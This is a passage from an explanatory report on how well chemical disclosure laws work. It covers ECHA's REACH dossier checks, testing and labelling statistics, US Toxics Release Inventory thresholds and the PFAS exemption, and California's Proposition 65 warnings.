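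ECHA has limited capacity to check dossiers. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists 190 concluded checks against a target of 200, a shortfall the agency attributed to staffing changes and IT problems. Because companies registering the same substance share hazard data, the 190 full checks covered more than 1,170 dossiers, by CIRS Group's count. When ECHA and the Commission planned to increase the number of checks up to 2027, they assumed they would get no additional resources and would have to move staff from other work.

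ECHA published its fourth report on the operation of REACH in June 2026, covering 2021 to 2025. Transition Pathways Platform's *Five years on* (2026), a notice on an EU website for industry, reports that dossiers have improved but that many substances still await full evaluation. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) lists the problems ECHA named, including the availability and quality of data and companies' delays in updating their registrations. Targeted checks can't show how far dossiers have improved overall, for the same reason they couldn't show a decline after 2013, so measuring the improvement would take another random sample.

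### Which data were missing

ECHA also broke down its requests from the 2016 checks by endpoint. The table covers the 147 full checks that led to a draft decision.

| Endpoint | Dossiers in which ECHA requested data | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental toxicity | 125 | 85% |
| Damage to genes | 106 | 72% |
| Reproductive toxicity | 88 | 60% |
| Long-term aquatic toxicity | 79 | 54% |
| Repeated-dose toxicity | 63 | 43% |
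| Biodegradation | 63 | 43% |
| Bioaccumulation | 26 | 18% |
| Carcinogenicity | 0 | 0% |

This pattern is closer to what the theory predicts, since developmental toxicity, which requires an expensive animal study, has the most gaps. But ECHA had searched for dossiers that might conceal this kind of hazard, so finding gaps there is unsurprising. Repeated-dose toxicity also requires a long animal study but had half as many gaps. The table is modest evidence that companies avoid the tests whose results could hurt them most, and it would be much stronger if the dossiers had been a random sample.

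The zero for carcinogenicity does not mean that companies had tested their chemicals for cancer. REACH lets ECHA demand a carcinogenicity study only under certain conditions, such as widespread use combined with signs of genetic damage or precancerous changes in other studies. A dossier can therefore comply fully without any cancer study, and an audit that checks only legal compliance will not count the missing study as a gap.

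Sometimes ECHA could not tell what substance a company had registered. Its 152 final decisions in 2016 contained 597 requests, 70 of which concerned the identity or composition of the substance. (The European Commission later reported that 70% of the decisions contained such requests, apparently mistaking the count for a percentage. The share is at most 46%.) These gaps can undermine the rest of the file, because if the composition is unclear, nobody can tell whether the toxicity studies used the same material that the company sells.

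### Rejected dossiers and revoked registrations

ECHA rejects very few dossiers at submission. Its stricter completeness check took effect on 21 June 2016, and the European Commission's *Annex 4 Implementation state of play* (2018) reports that ECHA had since rejected 42 dossiers, or 0.5% of those submitted. Only 14 of these were new registrations, which companies need to enter the market. The other 28 were updates to existing registrations, and the companies kept those registrations.

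The completeness check does not cover the quality of the data, which largely explains the gap between 0.5% and the 91% found in compliance checks. ECHA also allows companies a second attempt. By the end of 2016, staff had examined 1,297 dossiers by hand, about a third of those submitted, and sent back 267. After companies amended them, 95% of those sent back passed. Of the 420 substance descriptions that staff examined, 149 failed.

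So the check improves dossiers, even though it rejects few. ECHA also applied the new standard to old registrations. In July 2016 it wrote to the registrants of 24 dossiers that had left out hazard data without a valid reason, and by the end of the year 20 had supplied acceptable updates. These updates contained 15 studies of the registered substances, 21 studies of similar substances used for read-across, and 17 new justifications for leaving data out. The threat of losing a registration evidently worked on most of these companies. But less than a third of what they added was test data on their own substances, and much of the rest was argument that only a compliance check could assess.

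By the time of the Commission's 2018 document, ECHA had revoked three registrations as a result of these retrospective checks, though companies had submitted tens of thousands of dossiers. More recent totals are larger but hard to interpret. ECHA reports that in 2025 it issued 13,600 positive registration decisions and 151 negative ones, a refusal rate of about 1%, and some of the refused companies had not paid the fee. It also invalidated or revoked 206 registrations. Some of these belonged to companies that no longer existed, and ECHA also uses this procedure for companies that have stopped production or are under EU sanctions, so the total doesn't show how many companies lost market access over poor safety data.

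The "no data, no market" sanction thus applies mainly to incomplete files. ECHA has warned that it may also withdraw a registration if the company still hasn't clearly identified the substance after a formal decision.

### What companies did after ECHA found a gap

Many companies supplied the data before ECHA issued a final order. Of the compliance checks ECHA completed in 2013, 121 ended after the company received a draft decision and updated its dossier, while 159 went on to a final decision. The companies that responded to the draft probably already had the information or a better justification, or could easily get it. This suggests that part of the problem was carelessness or confusion about the rules, since a company deliberately avoiding an expensive test would have had reason to wait for the final order.

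Final decisions also led to compliance in most cases. In 2016, ECHA completed 355 follow-up evaluations after compliance checks and testing proposals, and found that 565 of the 612 endpoints (92%) met the requirements. For 201 of them, ECHA accepted an adaptation or some departure from the standard test or form of reporting.

However, nearly half of those 612 items concerned the identity of the substance or the chemical safety report. Companies can often correct these without a new animal study. Only 3% of the items on identity remained unresolved, compared with 12% of those on developmental toxicity. ECHA had begun to concentrate on the more demanding endpoints in 2015 and did not expect to evaluate companies' responses to the resulting decisions until late 2017.

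Companies complied less often in later years. According to CIRS Group, ECHA completed follow-up for 241 substances in 2025. Companies had provided the requested information in about 70% of cases, and ECHA referred the other 30% to national authorities for enforcement. Bergeson & Campbell give the same two figures for 2024, so one year's numbers may have been carried over into the next. In 2016, by contrast, ECHA closed around 90% of its follow-up cases as compliant, a few of them only after national authorities had stepped in. The newer requests are more often for long and expensive studies, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

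Referring a case to national authorities often works eventually. In 2016 ECHA closed 37 such cases after national authorities became involved and the company updated its dossier. But it also sent 33 new notices, and 65 cases, some dating back to 2012, remained unresolved at the end of the year. The expected fine *F* in the earlier worked example depends on which country the company is in and how that country's authorities respond.

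The new data sometimes reveal hazards that call for action. According to CIRS Group, after companies supplied additional data, ECHA referred more than 15% of the cases to member states and recommended that they consider further measures to control the risk. In 2025 ECHA also used information from compliance checks to finish three assessments of whether substances needed further regulation, and concluded in all three that they currently did not. These results are useful too, because before the checks nobody could tell which chemicals needed further action.

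ECHA's letters to companies offer a rough test of whether they also improve dossiers that nobody has audited yet. In 2016 the agency told the registrants of 270 substances that their chemicals were on a shortlist for closer examination. Within four months, companies had updated the dossiers for 40% of the substances. They mostly revised information about uses and tonnage, though some also improved hazard data or strengthened the case for an adaptation. Companies evidently react to the prospect of an inspection, but correcting a tonnage figure costs little and can even help a company by making its substance a lower priority. These updates give little reason to think that the prospect of a check is enough to make companies run expensive tests.

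### Whether outsiders can check a dossier

ECHA publishes much of the information in the dossiers on its website, so in principle university scientists, customers and campaigners could do some of the checking. For *Transparency of chemical risk assessment data under REACH*, Ingre-Khans, Ågerstrand and colleagues (2016) at Stockholm University collected the published data on repeated-dose toxicity for 60 substances to see whether a reader could follow the steps from the studies to the company's conclusions about hazard and risk. They also asked ECHA for the chemical safety reports on five substances.

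They found the reasoning hard to follow. They could not identify the source of most of the important studies because this information was confidential. ECHA also withheld some fields that might contain confidential information, even when the company had not asked for secrecy. Companies varied in how much they reported, and some of the information on risk appeared only in the chemical safety reports, which took much time and work to obtain. Most seriously, readers see only summaries of unpublished industry studies, so they can't tell whether a summary omits an unwelcome result.

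In *Reliability and relevance evaluations of REACH data* (2019), the same group examined how companies had judged the quality of their evidence on the 60 substances. A company gives each study a reliability score and is supposed to explain it, but many of the explanations were vague. Companies mostly justified a high score by saying that the laboratory had followed an official test guideline and good laboratory practice, a set of rules on how to run and document a study. Both are worth checking, but a study can meet these standards and still be poorly suited to the question. The Stockholm group argued that the system favours guideline studies, which companies usually commission, over academic research that may be just as informative. It also found too little attention to relevance, meaning whether a study addresses the hazard in question, both in companies' evaluations and in ECHA's guidance.

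Sixty substances and one endpoint are a narrow basis for conclusions about the whole database. ECHA has since rebuilt its public website, but that does not solve the problem of the missing laboratory reports. Officials rarely check the laboratory records either. ECHA can request an audit of a study when it or a member state doubts that the laboratory followed good practice, and it also requests some audits at random. In 2025 it requested 12 audits, 11 of them random, and received almost 14,000 registration dossiers, including updates.

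## How much new hazard information REACH produced

A dossier that fails an audit may still contain far more than the public knew about the chemical before REACH. In the late 1990s, even chemicals sold in large volumes often had no public hazard data. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Chemical Hazard Data Availability Study* (1998) looked for six basic types of data on nearly 3,000 chemicals with American volumes above a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) a year. It found all six for 7% of the chemicals and none for 43%. *Public Availability of Data on EU High Production Volume Chemicals* (1999), by Allanou, Hansen and van der Bilt, looked for the basic set of tests that the EU already required for newly invented chemicals. It covered about 2,500 chemicals with European volumes above 1,000 tonnes a year, and found the full set for 14%, part of it for 65% and no data for 21%.

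Both surveys covered only public data, and companies had other studies in their files. REACH could therefore improve on this baseline by making companies run new tests or hand over old studies. There is good evidence that they handed over a great many old studies. They also ran thousands of new tests, but most were of the cheaper kinds.

### The REACH Baseline Study

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, commissioned a study of the situation in 2007, before companies had registered any substances. *The REACH baseline study* (Heidorn, 2009) describes how researchers selected 237 substances at random, from high-volume chemicals down to those made at 10 tonnes a year, and included 27 that authorities already considered to be of very high concern. For each substance, they calculated a quality score and a risk score separately for workers, consumers, the environment, and people exposed through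 the environment, for example by drinking water.

The quality score runs from 1 for very good data to 100 for very poor data. A substance gets a high score if the assessor must rely on default assumptions, and a low one if there are representative measurements of exposure and a well-defined safe level. In 2007 the average was 42 for workers, 52 for consumers, 26 for the environment and 48 for people exposed through the environment.

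*REACH baseline study 10 years update* (Bunke, Oltmanns and colleagues, 2017) repeated the exercise with registrations up to September 2015. By then the law already applied to substances made at 100 tonnes or more, and the team analysed 94 of the reference substances in detail. The *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (European Commission, 2018) describes a clear improvement in data quality for all four groups, compared with 2012 and especially with 2007. Of the 94 substances, 76 had a chemical safety report and the other 18 did not legally need one. Three-quarters of the reports included estimates of workers' exposure.

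This is the most direct before-and-after evidence on REACH. The researchers chose the substances in advance, so they could not select only those whose data had improved. The finding is consistent with the poor audit results because the quality score mainly measures how complete the data are and, to a lesser extent, how good each study is. A dossier with six studies, two of them inadequate, fails an audit even though it is much better than an empty file.

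The two measurements also used different sources. The 2007 scores described publicly available data, while Bunke and colleagues worked with ECHA and used confidential information from the dossiers. A study that a company had kept unpublished since 1988 would therefore count as an improvement in 2015. That is a gain in disclosure, but the scores do not show how much of the improvement came from new research.

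The average risk scores, which compare people's estimated exposure to a substance with the level expected to be harmful, also fell. This is much weaker evidence that REACH worked, because new data can change a score even when exposure stays the same. For example, if nobody has measured a solvent in workplace air, an assessor might assume 20 milligrams per cubic metre. If the safe level is 5 milligrams, the ratio of exposure to safe level is 4. When the company registers the solvent and reports a measurement of 2 milligrams, the ratio drops to 0.4, although the workers are breathing the same air. If a new animal study then lowers the safe level to 1 milligram, the ratio rises to 2, so the discovery of a hazard makes the score worse.

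Heidorn foresaw such corrections in both directions, so he called the calculated risk "nominal". A company that has to assess exposure under REACH is also supposed to show that exposure stays below the safe level, so the ratios in its dossier should be low whether it has installed better ventilation or only refined its estimate. Some of the decline may have nothing to do with REACH, since other laws were reducing exposure to chemicals in the same years and the study had no comparison group.

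### Stricter hazard labels

A company's self-classification is more persuasive evidence, because a stricter label usually hurts sales. For some chemicals the EU also sets an official, legally binding classification, which may cover only some of the hazards. In FoBiG's *Impact of REACH on classification for human health hazards* (2014), Jan Oltmanns and colleagues compared the two for 142 substances with very high production volumes. Companies had classified a substantial number of these substances more strictly than the EU had, and often for additional hazards. This suggests that companies don't use dossiers only to make their chemicals look safe. However, these were among the most widely used chemicals in Europe and probably had more old studies to draw on than most.

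A larger comparison looked at 7,709 substances that appeared both in a European database of 2005 and in the EU's classification inventory of February 2016. The European Commission gives the changes for each type of hazard, some of which are shown here:

| Hazard | Change in number of self-classified substances | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 2,043 | 284% |
| Gene mutation | 1,731 | 3,329% |
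| Aquatic toxicity | 1,547 | 40% |
| Skin sensitisation | 1,192 | 132% |
| Acute toxicity | 1,077 | 32% |
| Reproductive toxicity | 384 | 229% |

The percentages partly reflect how many substances already had each label in 2005. Companies had classified only about 50 of these substances as mutagenic, for example. But labels for acute toxicity, which companies had long tested for, increased by only a third, while cancer labels nearly quadrupled. Not all of the increase is due to REACH. A separate EU law on classification and labelling replaced the old hazard categories during this period, so the researchers had to translate the 2005 labels into the new system before comparing them.

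New cancer tests can explain very little of the increase. By March 2016 companies had submitted only 15 carcinogenicity studies done since REACH took effect. If these had produced all the additional cancer labels, each study would have had to support about 136. Read-across lets one study count for several substances, but hardly for that many.

Most of the new labels must have come from reassessing existing knowledge. The Commission credits REACH registration with stricter labels for cancer, mutation or reproductive harm on more than 700 substances, which it attributes more to a better understanding of hazardous components and impurities than to experiments. An oil refinery product, for example, can count as carcinogenic because it contains at least 0.1% benzene. Scientists established decades ago that benzene causes leukaemia, so the company only has to find out how much the product contains.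 That may be more useful to a worker handling the product than another rat study, but it is different from discovering that a supposedly harmless chemical causes cancer.

Reproductive toxicity is a partial exception. REACH required more in this area than earlier laws had. New data and pressure from regulators explain more of the changes there than they do for cancer or mutations.

Companies can also avoid some tests by giving a substance a strict label. REACH excuses a company from reproductive toxicity studies if its substance is a known carcinogen that damages genes and the company controls the risks accordingly. Officials have confirmed only a small fraction of the hazards companies declared. From June 2008 to April 2016, the EU adopted 41 official classifications for cancer and 13 for mutations. Across all hazards, it classified about 56 substances a year, down from an average of 190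 under the previous law. The Commission attributes the drop partly to closer scrutiny and limited staff in the member states.

### New tests and old ones

In 2003 the Commission's research centre forecast how many tests REACH would require, after allowing for read-across, computer predictions and justified omissions. The Commission later compared the forecast with what companies had submitted by March 2016. The last column shows proposals for further tests that ECHA had decided on, or that the Commission was finalising decisions on, by the end of 2016.

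| Type of test | Forecast | Submitted | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene damage, without animals | 2,916 | 3,187 | Not applicable |
| Gene damage, in animals | 6,580 | 297 | Not applicable |
| Skin sensitisation | 10,293 | 1,619 | Not applicable |
| Repeated-dose toxicity | 4,751 | 775 | 359 |
| Developmental toxicity | 2,893 | 369 | 467 |
| Reproductive toxicity | 2,135 | 73 | 183 |
| Carcinogenicity | 121 | 15 | 0 |

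Only the cheap tests on bacteria and cell cultures reached the forecast number. Even if every proposal produced a separate study, companies would have done 29% of the expected developmental toxicity studies and 12% of the expected reproductive ones. The forecast included low-volume chemicals that companies did not have to register until 2018, which helps to explain the gap for skin sensitisation. It can explain little of the gap for developmental toxicity, because that test is standard only from 100 tonnes, and the deadline for registering those substances passed in 2013.

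Running fewer tests than forecast does not by itself mean that companies broke the law, which requires them to avoid animal tests where they can. The shortfall would be good news if the adaptations that replaced the tests were sound. But most of the adaptations that ECHA had examined in its compliance checks did not meet the rules, so many of the missing tests left gaps in the data. Even so, the Commission estimates that companies spent about €2.3 billion in total to meet the first two registration deadlines, much of it on gathering data and compiling dossiers.

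By March 2016 companies had submitted 15,188 different studies dating from 2009 or later, and about two and a half times as many older ones. Only 2,471 of the new studies, or 16%, concerned the more demanding human health endpoints, and more than half of these were screening studies for reproductive toxicity or 28-day repeated-dose studies. Norvane passed a reproductive toxicity screening study that missed the damage it causes to the foetus.

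The share of new studies has grown since 2016. In ECHA's *The use of alternatives to testing on animals for the REACH Regulation* (2023), which covers 12,439 substances registered by July 2022, 53% of the experimental studies predated REACH, down from roughly 71% in 2016. The size of the change is uncertain because the agency's software can't always distinguish duplicate entries from separate studies. In the 2023 report, the pre-REACH share was 52% for developmental toxicity studies, 61% for reproductive toxicity and 65% for long-term repeated-dose toxicity.

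ECHA says REACH has opened up an enormous collection of existing research, but its figures don't show how much of that research was already public. The figures also overstate how much new testing REACH prompted, because ECHA attributes every study since 2009 to the law. Some companies ran tests to satisfy regulators in other countries. Companies often gave this reason when ECHA asked why they had done demanding animal studies without first submitting a proposal.

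ECHA's figures also suggest that the expensive studies come more from compliance checks than from the entry requirement. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of substances in the 100-to-1,000-tonne band with a guideline study of developmental toxicity rose by 7.9 percentage points, and the share with a long-term repeated-dose study rose by 6.6 points. ECHA attributes the growth in long-term animal data mainly to its compliance checks, in which it rejected adaptations (arguments that companies had submitted in place of studies) and ordered tests.

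ECHA published its next report in June 2026, with data up to July 2025. According to CIRS, about half of the studies still predate REACH. Companies met 31.9% of the information requirements with experiments, up from 30.9% three years earlier, and 36.7% with adaptations, almost unchanged. The rest were mostly cases where REACH did not require the information. New registrations now add less to the database. Companies registered only 424 new substances that needed hazard data in 2022–2025, about half as many as in the previous three years, and 74% of them were in the lowest tonnage band.

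REACH requires little data on substances registered at 1 to 10 tonnes, and companies do not always provide it. In 2018 the Commission noticed that these substances appeared to be less mutagenic than those made in larger amounts. There is no obvious reason for such a difference, so it suspected that companies were not doing the follow-up study that REACH requires after a positive result in the standard bacterial test.

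Companies are also supposed to update their dossiers on their own initiative when they learn something new. But by 2016, they had never updated around 29,000 registrations, or 64% of the total. ECHA could link more than 30% of the updates it did receive to a campaign in which it sent about 8,000 letters.

### What governments found when they asked for more

When officials suspect that a substance is dangerous, a member state can carry out a substance evaluation and demand information beyond the standard requirements. The *Chemical Evaluation report* by the EEB, a federation of environmental groups, counted 196 substances under evaluation. Member states had concluded that the available information could not show that 126 of them (64%) were safe. Getting the missing information extended the procedure to between seven and nine years, during which companies kept selling the substances.

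In a later count of 268 evaluations, authorities concluded that 137 of the substances (51%) needed further regulation. Member states had picked these substances on suspicion, so the percentage can't be applied to all registered chemicals. It does show that the suspicions were often right and that registration alone had not settled them. The dossiers still helped authorities decide where to look.

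There is less evidence of how this information affected people's health. *Development of REACH* (2021), a literature review by the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt), names more and better information as an important benefit of the law but found very few attempts to quantify the benefits. In a survey for the Commission, around 53% of companies reported that REACH had led them to improve their safety measures, most often with protective equipment and new instructions. Companies have some reason to overstate their improvements to the Commission, but it is plausible that many started providing gloves after reading a new hazard label.

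### The United States and Britain

Companies might have produced some of this information without REACH, and the American system gives a rough idea of how much. Since the late 1970s, a company in the United States has had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before making a new chemical and submit the safety data it has, but the law requires no minimum set of tests. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that, by the agency's estimate, about 15% of these notices included any health or safety test data. Officials mostly had to predict the hazards from the chemical's structure. Since 2016, the agency has had to reach a decision on a new chemical's risks before the company can sell it, but the law still sets no standard tests.

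The contrast with REACH suggests that few companies test new chemicals unless they have to. But this comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because American companies send their notices early in a product's development, and many of the chemicals never reach the market. A European company doesn't need a full registration until it makes a tonne of a chemical a year, and by then it has more reason to invest in tests.

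The American record is better for existing chemicals. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency launched the High Production Volume Challenge, which invited companies to "sponsor" some 2,800 widely used chemicals by publishing basic hazard data on them. By 2005 all but about 300 had a sponsor. Companies could use old studies and read-across, as under REACH, and the programme did not ask for cancer studies. Nor was it entirely voluntary, since the agency could threaten to order tests if nobody came forward. Still, it shows that companies will supply much of the basic data on well-known chemicals without a threat to their right to sell them. REACH is therefore more likely to add information on smaller-volume chemicals and from longer studies. The two programmes also overlapped, because many of the same chemicals are sold on both continents and a European registrant could reuse a study done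 for the American programme. ECHA would count such a study as old in its figures if it dated from before 2009.

Britain comes closer to a controlled comparison. When it left the EU's regulatory system in 2021, it copied REACH into its own law and recognised existing registrations, but gave their holders extra time to submit the data. *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, from the British regulator HSE, says that most dossiers submitted by the end of 2025 contained little data because of this extension. The studies already existed for many of these substances, which had full dossiers in the EU. But the rights to use a study in Britain can cost money, and companies had little reason to pay before the deadline. Britain had in effect suspended "no data, no market", which brings in data only when regulators enforce it at the time of sale.

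Chemicals that were not registered in the EU before 2021 get no such extension. HSE had received 116 registrations for these by the end of 2025 and checked 51, of which 11 (22%) needed more data. That is far below the failure rates in ECHA's checks, but 40 of the 51 were in the lowest tonnage band, where companies have to submit less data and so have fewer chances to fall short.

The British experience can show what happens when a government postpones the duty to submit data, but not whether companies would have run the tests without REACH, because companies still send British regulators studies done for the EU. For one tin compound, for example, HSE requested a test on cultured cells, while ECHA requested an animal study of the same hazard. The company did the animal study for ECHA and sent the results to HSE, which accepted them.

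## How companies used thresholds, exemptions and blanket warnings

Besides filing a weak dossier, a company can avoid giving regulators information by claiming an exemption, staying below a threshold, leaving an old file untouched or selling without registering. In California, it can also print a warning instead of finding out whether its product needs one. A company that takes an exemption it qualifies for is doing what the legislators allowed, although critics often call this gaming along with the rest, and only a change in the law will make it report more. Guidance may be enough for a company that has misunderstood its duties, but one that knowingly ignores them is evading the law, and only inspections and penalties are likely to help. Files rarely show what a company knew, so there is much more evidence of missing information than of evasion.

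### Intermediates and tonnage under REACH

Intermediates make up about a third of the chemicals produced in the EU by weight, according to figures the European Commission cites. Companies usually need no new data for an intermediate kept under strict containment, which makes the status valuable. For several years, they could claim it with hardly any explanation.

ECHA began to check these claims in 2011, giving priority to substances that authorities had already identified as of very high concern. About 95% of the dossiers it examined contained no information on how the substance was used. ECHA asked the companies for details, but only 60% supplied enough to confirm that the substance was an intermediate. The agency had to pursue the other cases further or involve national authorities. A few companies said they would show the information only to inspectors.

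Most companies that left the entries blank could support their claim when ECHA asked, so most of the blanks were omissions rather than false claims. The 40% that could not are more worrying, although some may have had a genuine intermediate and described it badly. ECHA had started with the most hazardous substances, so the percentages may not hold for intermediates in general. By 2016 more than half of the dossiers it examined contained enough information, an improvement the Commission attributes partly to better awareness of the rules. This suggests that error was a large part of the problem. Evasion is still possible, because a company that misuses the category can also learn to write a better description, and only an inspector can see whether the equipment is sealed.

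By 2018 regulators generally agreed that volumes used as intermediates under strict containment don't count towards a substance's tonnage band. Suppose the German maker of norvane sells 70 of its 160 tonnes to a plant that converts the solvent into another chemical in sealed equipment. Only 90 tonnes count, so the company no longer has to propose the developmental study that would have revealed the damage to the foetus. This is lawful if the containment is real. But companies don't have to state the tonnage of such intermediates in their dossiers, so ECHA cannot use the dossiers to check the subtraction.

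The theory also predicted that companies would keep their volumes just below the thresholds. Testing this would require counting registrations slightly below and slightly above a threshold, say 100 tonnes, to see whether unusually many fall just below it, where registration is cheaper. The Commission's 2018 discussion of dossier quality contains no such count, so it doesn't show whether companies did this. The unreported volumes of intermediates would also make a count hard to interpret.

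### Old files and missing registrations

As of 2016, companies had never updated 64% of registrations (29,000). Some of these were lawful, because a company has to update its dossier only when something relevant changes. ECHA has never worked out how many updates it should expect, but a survey by the agency gives some idea of the shortfall. Only a quarter of dossier owners reviewed their data routinely, another half did so occasionally, and about a quarter of the reviews showed that the dossier needed an update. If the same share of the 29,000 registrations needed one, a single round of reviews would find about 7,000 overdue updates.

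The survey suggests that companies neglected their REACH data more than they concealed it. Three-quarters of the respondents had no system for managing the data, and half of the updates followed a direct request from ECHA, while a tenth followed a request from a customer. The response to ECHA's 2016 letters about shortlisted substances also suggests neglect. Companies updated 40% of the dossiers within four months, which is too short for most long animal studies, so they were mostly submitting information they already had or could easily find.

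Companies also faced few consequences for neglecting their dossiers. Führ, Schenten and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing REACH*, a study for the German Environment Agency, point out that ECHA's early completeness check was purely technical and let in dossiers without meaningful information, including those for the highest-volume substances. The registrations stayed valid even if a later check exposed the gaps. Since 2016, updates have had to pass a stricter ECHA check, so a company with a thin dossier from 2010 had some reason not to update it.

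Some companies broke the rules on joint registration. In 2016 about 700 registrations were still outside the joint system and had not used the permitted route for filing data separately. A company that files alone can avoid paying its share of other companies' studies. Some of these cases probably began as disputes, since companies often complained to national authorities about high or unexpected prices for data. ECHA blocked new filings of this kind in its software in January 2016. It then wrote to 157 of the registrants, threatening to revoke their registrations unless they joined the joint registration or opened a formal dispute.

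Other companies sell chemicals without any registration. *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026), a notice on the EU Chemicals Platform, reports on 2,603 checks of imports by national inspectors. One in three of the substances they checked in imported mixtures, a category that includes paints and cleaners, lacked a required registration. The inspectors chose their targets, so the rate among all such imports may differ. The project recommended that importers learn about their duties before importing, which suggests that ignorance was common, but the results don't show how many importers were unaware of REACH and how many knowingly ignored it.

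Audits of dossiers cannot detect missing registrations, because ECHA selects its compliance checks from the registrations it has received. Customs checks can, and they enforce "no data, no market" in practice. When inspectors found a non-compliant product before its release onto the market, they almost always turned it away or let it in only after the importer had corrected the fault.

### How thresholds distort the Toxics Release Inventory

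A plant's duty to report to the TRI depends mainly on how much of a chemical it makes or uses, not on how much it releases. Suppose a plant uses 10,400 pounds of a degreaser one year and releases 6,000 pounds of it into the air. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 5,700. Its use is now below the 10,000-pound threshold, so it files no report. Total releases in the TRI fall by 6,000 pounds, although the plant's actual releases fell by only 300.

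*What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) used data from Massachusetts, which has its own reporting law, to estimate how much reporting thresholds distort the data. Up to 40% of the decline in reported releases there may have come from plants that stopped reporting because of the thresholds. Thresholds also distort comparisons between plants, because a plant that uses slightly too little of a chemical to report can look as clean as one that releases nothing. When Bennear ranked facilities in four groups by their releases, ignoring the thresholds put a facility in the wrong group up to 45% of the time.

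Both figures are upper estimates from one state, but they weaken the usual evidence that disclosure reduced pollution, which is the fall in reported totals. They do not show misconduct. A plant below the threshold has nothing to report, and the distortion is the same whether its managers aimed for the threshold or merely lost a customer. (Plants that do report can also get their figures wrong, which is a separate problem.)

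Reported totals can also rise without any increase in pollution. The EPA (2001) cut the reporting threshold for lead and most lead compounds to 100 pounds, from the usual 25,000 or 10,000. In the first year under the new threshold, reported lead releases rose from 374 million to 443 million pounds, and EPA's *Latest Toxic Release Inventory Shows Continued Decline* (2003) attributed the increase to the rule. The 69 million extra pounds are a net figure that also reflects changes at plants that were already reporting. Still, plants had evidently left a good deal of lead out of their reports legally under the old thresholds.

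### The short form and its reversal

In December 2006 the EPA instead loosened its reporting rules. Plants report most chemicals on a long form, which gives the quantities released into air, water and land. For small amounts they can use a short form, which names the chemical but gives no quantities. Previously, a plant could use the short form if its releases and other waste containing the chemical totaled no more than 500 pounds a year. The EPA's *TRI Burden Reduction Rule* raised this limit to 5,000 pounds, of which up to 2,000 could be releases. It also let plants use the short form for persistent toxic chemicals such as mercury for the first time, provided that they released none.

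The EPA estimated that the change would remove details on less than 1% of the pounds released nationwide. GAO's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), a report by Congress's auditors, found that it could remove more than 22,000 of nearly 79,000 long forms, and that more than 3,500 facilities would no longer have to report any quantities. Both estimates can be correct because a few mines and power stations account for a large share of the total weight, but the national total is of little use to someone who lives next to a small plating works. The EPA estimated that industry would save about $6 million a year, or less than $300 for each long form at risk, and GAO thought even this was too high.

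GAO's figures are estimates of what plants could stop reporting, not a count of what they did stop reporting. Congress restored the old limits in March 2009, and EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Form A Eligibility Revisions* confirms that plants again had to use the long form for persistent toxic chemicals. Companies that used the short form in the meantime were using an option the government had given them. According to GAO, EPA managers had promised the White House budget office to reduce the reporting burden by the end of 2006, and in their hurry to adopt the change they skipped steps in the agency's own procedure, including a proper analysis of costs and benefits.

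### PFAS and the concentration exemption

PFAS are a large family of fluorinated chemicals that break down extremely slowly and that most Americans have been exposed to. In December 2019 Congress added them to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), starting with 172 substances, and set a low reporting threshold of 100 pounds for each. EPA's *Changes to Reporting Requirements for Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* (2022) lists only 89 reports from 38 facilities for the first year. For the second year, 45 facilities filed 92 forms, out of 75,890 for all chemicals, according to JD Supra.

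Congress had lowered the threshold but left an older exemption in place. A plant could ignore any quantity of a listed chemical that made up less than 1% of a mixture it bought, or less than 0.1% if the chemical was a carcinogen. In the EPA's example, a plant that used 100,000 pounds of a product containing 0.5% of a PFAS could leave all 500 pounds of the PFAS out of its report, even though that was five times the threshold. Suppliers had the same exemption, so they didn't have to tell customers about a PFAS below these concentrations, and a plant might not know that a mixture contained one.

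The pattern of reports fits this explanation. Most came from PFAS manufacturers and waste sites, and few came from the many factories that use PFAS in coatings and other products. The EPA contacted some facilities that it suspected of using PFAS. According to the consultancy Ramboll, all of them replied that they used PFAS only below the exempt concentration. If that was true, they were using the exemption lawfully, but the replies are not measurements, and a company hiding higher concentrations would have given the same answer.

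The EPA ended the exemption for PFAS starting with the 2024 reporting year, with the first reports due in July 2025. The EPA (2023) also required suppliers to tell customers about low concentrations of PFAS and other chemicals of special concern. Before making these changes, it estimated that they would add 605 to 1,997 long forms a year, at least seven times the number filed in the first year. By that estimate, the exemption had kept out most of the information that Congress wanted.

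### Why a company would warn without testing

Under Proposition 65, companies can avoid pressure to investigate by giving warnings that aren't required. Private enforcers have little reason to sue a company that warns, while a company that gives no warning may have to prove in court that exposure is low enough not to require one.

The Los Angeles Times' *You see the warnings everywhere. But does Prop. 65 really protect you?* (2020) describes what such proof involves. Enforcers had accused makers of fishing lures of exposing anglers to phthalates, which soften plastic. A toxicologist worked out how often and how long people fish, how often they touch a lure and then their mouths, and how much phthalate comes off on their fingers. The toxicologist used these figures to calculate a maximum concentration for the lures, and in 2019 a judge approved a $90,000 settlement that included this limit.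 A company can also ask the state to rule that its product is safe to use, but the state had issued only nine such rulings in 32 years.

Good test results do not always protect a company from legal action either. When 19 tea companies agreed to settle a case about lead, the state attorney general pointed out that, in the enforcer's own tests, teas from 15 of them had never exceeded the proposed settlement's limit. The enforcer's lawyer replied that tea within that limit could still expose people to more lead than the law allows without a warning, and that other tests had found higher levels. The judge approved the settlement.

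A rough calculation shows why warning is financially attractive. Companies paid $35 million in 829 settlements in 2018, or about $42,000 each. A lawyer who commented on the warning rules estimated that a company selling 15 models of bicycle or motorcycle could spend more than $50,000 a year on testing parts. Suppose such a company has sales of $2 million, earns 20 cents of profit per dollar of sales, and faces a 5% chance of a settlement each year if it neither tests nor warns. Doing nothing would then cost it an average of $2,100 a year, plus its own legal fees. A warning costs almost nothing to print, so it is cheaper than testing unless it reduces sales by more than 12.5%. It is also cheaper than doing nothing if it reduces sales by less than about 0.5%, or somewhat more once legal fees are included.

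The choice therefore depends on how customers react to a warning, and they react less as warnings spread. If every bicycle in the shop carries the same warning, a buyer cannot avoid it by choosing another brand, so each unnecessary warning makes the next one less likely to drive customers away. Companies whose customers do care have more reason to avoid the warning, and some replace the chemical instead.

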